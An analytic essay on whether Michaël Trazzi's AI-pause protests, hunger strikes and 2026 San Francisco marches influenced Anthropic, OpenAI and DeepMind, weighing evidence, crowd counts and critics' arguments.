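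In July the companies moved towards what Samin had wanted. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Amodei and Pachocki had signed the employees' letter asking the US government for tools to pace AI development, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed it. Fortune (2026) described the need for someone to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A government could do both much better than a group of competitors. But endorsing the letter doesn't meet Trazzi's demand, because a company can support it without promising that it would ever stop.

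Hassabis made his own proposal that month. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, he wanted the US to set up a standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown. This is close to the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, because the slowdown would depend on what somebody found in a model. Under Trazzi's version, DeepMind would have to stop once the others did, even if every model had passed its tests.

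By September, Pachocki hoped companies would slow down without waiting for a treaty. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted him as expecting voluntary slowdowns to "become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety bars. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He didn't commit OpenAI to anything.

### The appeal to San Francisco

In the same month, Trazzi called on San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier model development in the city, because the US government hadn't answered Amodei's and Altman's calls for it to step in. Elsewhere in the announcement he called the pause a "full pacing", which could mean something milder. Amodei and Altman were asking for roughly what Samin had recommended a year earlier. As Trazzi described their calls, neither man promised anything about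 what his own company would do, but Trazzi didn't complain about that this time.

Trazzi's demand was no longer conditional, because he wanted the city to act whether or not anyone else did. He invited the companies' employees to join him in asking. A local order might stop OpenAI's and Anthropic's work in San Francisco, but it wouldn't bind DeepMind in London or any lab in China. The San Francisco companies could therefore object that they would have to stop while their competitors continued. Trazzi had designed his original demand to avoid that objection, and had said a year earlier that he wasn't asking one lab to halt alone.

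## Whether protest can change what AI companies do

Many people who share Trazzi's fears don't march. He thought some of them were trying to make superintelligence safe because stopping the race looked nearly impossible, while people like him had made the opposite bet. He also described a third group, who are deeply uncertain about both approaches and want each to get enough resources.

This is a useful way of dividing people up, but it leaves out how much difference one more person would make. Suppose a pause has a 5% chance of happening, and safety research has a 30% chance of succeeding without one. If a few hundred extra campaigners could raise the 5% to 7%, while a few hundred extra researchers could only raise the 30% to 31%, a newcomer should probably campaign. I.e. somebody can think a pause is very unlikely and still be right to march. (The numbers are invented.)

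This is harder to work out because people dispute whether safety research gives companies cover to race. If a company's safety team reassures outsiders and attracts recruits who would otherwise have objected, it may speed up the race while trying to make it survivable. How much this matters depends on how fast the company would move without the team, which nobody can observe.

Trazzi also asked a safety researcher how confident they were that safety researchers from more than one lab could coordinate at "crunch time". He asked how ordinary safety research compared with policy work that would help safety teams coordinate or give them more time. So he seems to see the people inside the companies partly as a political force, and his case for protest relies on them.

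### How a march is supposed to lead to a pause

Trazzi gave the fullest account of his theory of change in his reply to Katja Grace's post *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), which argued against people who want to pause AI later but not yet. Grace thought that stopping would take a while, that pausing once would make it easier to pause again, and that by the time everyone was confident the models were dangerous, it would be very late to start. Trazzi agreed and listed four ways protesting now could help.

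Trazzi wanted to build a coalition with organisations that already campaign on other issues, and to get press coverage, which makes politicians pay more attention. He also wanted to push the companies into making more conditional statements about pausing, and to make a pause such a common topic that their chief executives couldn't avoid it.

Together with what he said elsewhere, Trazzi's statements suggest roughly this plan. A protest outside an office starts arguments among the employees and attracts journalists. The arguments and coverage make it awkward for the chief executive to say nothing, so he makes a public commitment. Once all the chief executives have made one, somebody can hold them to it. At the March 2026 protest, Trazzi said that with everyone agreed on a conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI" (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic,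 OpenAI, xAI*).

The last step of the plan is the weakest. Mikhail Samin, the critic who wanted the companies to lobby for a government order, would have involved the government much earlier. Trazzi's sequence makes sense if public commitments make a law easier to pass, but a chief executive can make a commitment and then lobby against every bill that would enforce it.

People also disagree about how early protests need to start. One commenter on Grace's post thought the US government's recent controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, showed that it could restrain AI companies very quickly if it wanted to. Another expected a much slower process, in which the first round of international talks fails and governments eventually agree to a pause that begins two years later. Protesting early looks better if the process is slow. But the first commenter also thought campaigners should build political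 will now, because a quick response would depend on it.

Early success could also backfire. A third commenter put the odds at about 50-50 that an early pause would make a later one less likely, for instance if China caught up during it. Another pointed out that the pause people got might differ from the one they wanted, perhaps with an exemption that gave the most advanced AI to the National Security Agency. Trazzi's four points are about getting a pause onto the agenda and don't help much with what happens after that.

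### Why start with a company that cares about safety

Trazzi defended Guido Reichstadter's decision to hold his hunger strike outside Anthropic, though he admitted that the most reckless company seemed the obvious place to protest. He thought a company full of people who worry about AI would find a hunger striker harder to ignore. He also expected OpenAI to remove a striker sooner, because members of Stop AI, Reichstadter's group, had already got into trouble there for things like chaining themselves to the building. If Anthropic's security guards removed a striker, he thought, the removal would cause more debate than it would at OpenAI.

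His example was Anthropic, which he believed Amazon and safety-conscious employees had pressured over SB 1047. If he was right, employees can influence a policy decision. However, this is his belief about what happened inside the company, and it concerns an investor, Amazon, as well as employees. A protester with a folding chair and a chalkboard might influence an engineer who walks past every morning, but it's hard to see how he could influence Amazon.

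The employees' letter of July 2026 is better evidence that people inside the companies can act together. But Clark noted that the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic's chief executive. Because these leaders also signed, it's difficult to tell whether the staff pressured them or agreed with them.

Another worry is that if only the most careful company gives in to protesters, less careful ones will get ahead. Trazzi's conditional demand mostly avoids this problem because no company has to stop alone. By 2026 he was also marching on several companies in one afternoon.

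### The three marches

On 21 March 2026 the marchers went from Anthropic to OpenAI and then xAI. Trazzi had expected about 140 people. Campbell reported "dozens" outside Anthropic at the start. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) put the total at nearly 200, and one of the speakers recalled about 150 in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* (2026). Trazzi had complained in 2024 that no protest was reaching 100 people, and either of the last two estimates would exceed that.

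Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, gave the speech that most impressed this speaker. Fithian had come from his son's birthday party, and he imagined one day being able to tell his son that adults had marched to give him a future.

The march on 11 July was bigger and went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups. Hunter (2026) reported "hundreds" in *Photos*, a report for the local news site Mission Local, and Sloan put the crowd in the "low hundreds". Sloan also wondered who had paid for the marching band.

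On 17 September, Trazzi's group marched to City Hall to ask San Francisco for an emergency pause. Torrez reported about two dozen protesters (*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). Eastman, in a hostile commentary, called them a "small but vocal contingent" (*Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, 2026). Neither the mayor nor the Board of Supervisors appears to have declared an emergency.

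These numbers are a poor guide to whether the movement grew and then collapsed, because the first two marches were on Saturday afternoons, whereas the third began at 9am on a Thursday with about two days' notice. Still, the smallest march came just as the companies were changing course fastest, so the size of the crowd wasn't what was changing the executives' minds that week. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, noted that Amodei had just endorsed slowing down the race and that OpenAI was postponing its stock market listing.

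### Did the film move Hassabis?

Trazzi's best-known claim of success concerns an interview at Davos, in which Emily Chang asked Hassabis about a conditional pause and he gave a cautious yes. Shortly before the interview, Trazzi had released a 22-minute documentary about the DeepMind strike, which he announced on 8 January in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (2026). Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates the interview to 20 January, 12 days after the announcement.

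The film cost about $13,500 in contractors' fees, including about $8,000 for editing and $1,500 for the script. The rest went on things like sound mixing and voice-over. Trazzi told donors, who had covered $4,500, that the film had received 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time, or a little under two minutes per view. That is equivalent to about 7,100 complete showings, which is respectable for a short film about a protest but much less impressive than 87,000 views.

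The total audience may not matter much, though, if the right people were in it. Trazzi received many comments from friends at DeepMind after the film came out. He assumed from this that people at the company had watched it, and that the film had either pressured Hassabis or led to Chang's question.

The second of these claims is more plausible. Hassabis was answering a question from Chang, so the main thing to explain is why she asked it. Her wording was close to Trazzi's demand, which Stop The AI Race later described as the main request of the 2025 protest. In his reply to Grace, Trazzi also credited the hunger strike, rather than the film, with getting the question asked. Several news outlets had covered the strike, so Chang could have known about the demand without seeing the film.

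She could also have thought of the question herself. Hassabis had objected to the 2023 pause letter because only the signatories would stop, and an interviewer who knew this might ask what he would do if everyone stopped. His answer may not have been new either. He said of the technology that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast" in an interview before Davos, reported in Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. He was thinking about shortages of memory chips and a decline in open research, not about protesters.

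The twelve-day gap is suggestive, but it is weak evidence that the film led to the question. Suppose there was a 30% chance that somebody would ask Hassabis this at Davos without the film, and a 40% chance with it. Given that somebody did ask, the chance that the film made the difference is the extra 10 points divided by 40, or 25%, assuming the film couldn't have put anyone off asking. For that figure to exceed 50%, the film must have more than doubled the chance of the question.

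Chang could settle much of this by saying where the question came from. To support the claim that the film pressured Hassabis, we'd need someone at DeepMind to say that he had seen it or discussed it with staff. If he gave the same answer in an earlier interview, that would count strongly against the claim, although the film might still have prompted Chang's question. For now, it seems reasonable to give the strike and the film together some credit for the question, but very little for Hassabis's opinion.

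### What else was moving the companies

Trazzi also credited the March protest with influencing later statements by Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic made a conditional statement about pausing, and OpenAI wrote that it expected coordination, including slowing frontier development, to become more important. He said he had reasons to believe the protest had been "instrumental" for OpenAI's statement but had to keep them private for now. He may be right, but others can't check the claim, so it shouldn't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust his judgement.

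The companies had other reasons to speak up. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic's call for the option to pause came with a warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The July letter was about the same worry. The Hugging Face hack came next, and *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* treats it as the incident that ended researchers' optimism. The September remarks by Pachocki that Sloan quoted were also about unsolved problems in alignment and monitoring.

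These explanations don't rule out Trazzi's, because a company that had given in to protesters would probably give technical reasons anyway. But they fit the timing at least as well as his, and they also explain why the companies kept moving in September, when hardly anyone was marching.

### Villains, vibes and self-harm

Samin thought hunger strikes can be very powerful when the demand is just and the target must either give in or look like a villain. He criticised these strikes partly because he thought they didn't meet that standard. Trazzi replied that the criticism mostly applied to Reichstadter's strike, and that he had never framed Hassabis as a villain.

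Samin answered that a hunger strike makes the other side look evil whether or not the striker wants it to, because the public sees somebody suffering while an executive refuses to act. Someone else asked whether any protest could avoid this when it accuses its target of causing human extinction. Samin replied that other protests can attack a decision without trying to make people see the other side as evil. He has a point, especially since Trazzi was hoping that Hassabis would say yes. A march is a better way to seek a conditional promise, because the marchers can thank an executive who makes one and move on to the next office.

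When the strikers were accused of acting on "vibes", Trazzi said he'd be happy to look back at the end of the year, and Samin suggested posting predictions in advance. In January, Trazzi offered the film as the best follow-up he could give. The film can explain why he went on strike, but it's a poor test of whether the strike worked, because he chose what to put in it. A forecast like "a DeepMind executive will comment publicly on a conditional pause by March" would have been much more convincing.

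A harsher critic, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that Reichstadter's strike looked closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. The commenter argued that the strike couldn't force Anthropic to do anything and would attract attention only from people who already agreed, while harming Reichstadter and risking that others would copy him.

The prediction about attention was too pessimistic, at least for the London strike, which The Verge, The Telegraph, Sky News and Le Monde covered. The worry about copying was reasonable, since Reichstadter's example had helped draw Trazzi in, and Trazzi had to stop after seven days on medical advice. But Trazzi had hoped the strikes would spread, so he saw copying as a benefit. Whether it is a benefit depends on what the strikes achieve and on whether future strikers follow medical advice to stop.

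Another commenter had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that they work, but was still very uncertain about hunger strikes, which are different enough that the evidence might not carry over. The same caution applies to Trazzi's marches, which drew only a couple of hundred people.

### Getting past friends of friends

Small protests can grow, but the March speaker noticed that virtually everybody had come because they knew someone else who was going. Flyers did very little. After the march, about fifty of the protesters went to Dolores Park, where far more people were lying in the sun than had marched, and the speaker wondered how to get the sunbathers to join in. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, about a gathering of the PauseAI movement, similarly describes the protest there as good for solidarity but says it got limited attention from outsiders.

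Trazzi's solution was to recruit organisations. The July coalition included the National Union of Healthcare Workers, and he hoped to add groups like the League of Women Voters. He passed on Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants were from the AI safety community and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups", a mix Alexander thought was necessary.

Alexander is probably right that the AI safety community is too small to hold a large street protest by itself, but allies can want different things. People worried about their jobs might settle for limits on automation at work, and people who oppose a data centre might be satisfied if the company built it elsewhere. Neither outcome would slow the race much. Bringing in these allies would also make the protest's message less clear, and its clarity was what had attracted Sloan.

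A larger movement also has less control over who listens to it. Fortune reported in April 2026 that experts saw parallels to the Industrial Revolution after attacks on Sam Altman's home. Such attacks raise an uncomfortable question for protest groups about whether telling people that a few companies may kill everyone encourages violence. The groups can reply that the companies' own leaders have warned of extinction, and that a peaceful march gives frightened people something useful to do. Sloan found the July crowd "goofy and polite", which is reassuring about the people who came, but someone inclined to violence may never attend a march.

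Holly Elmore argued for organising early, saying that somebody has to build the network before a shock arrives. The Hugging Face hack was a fairly good test of this, and the result disappointed for Trazzi's campaign. A few weeks after the hack, when two chief executives were asking the government to step in, his call for a rapid response brought out about two dozen people. Other organisers may have done better with more time. In October, KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported a nationwide protest, including a rally outside OpenAI, that called on Congress to regulate AI.
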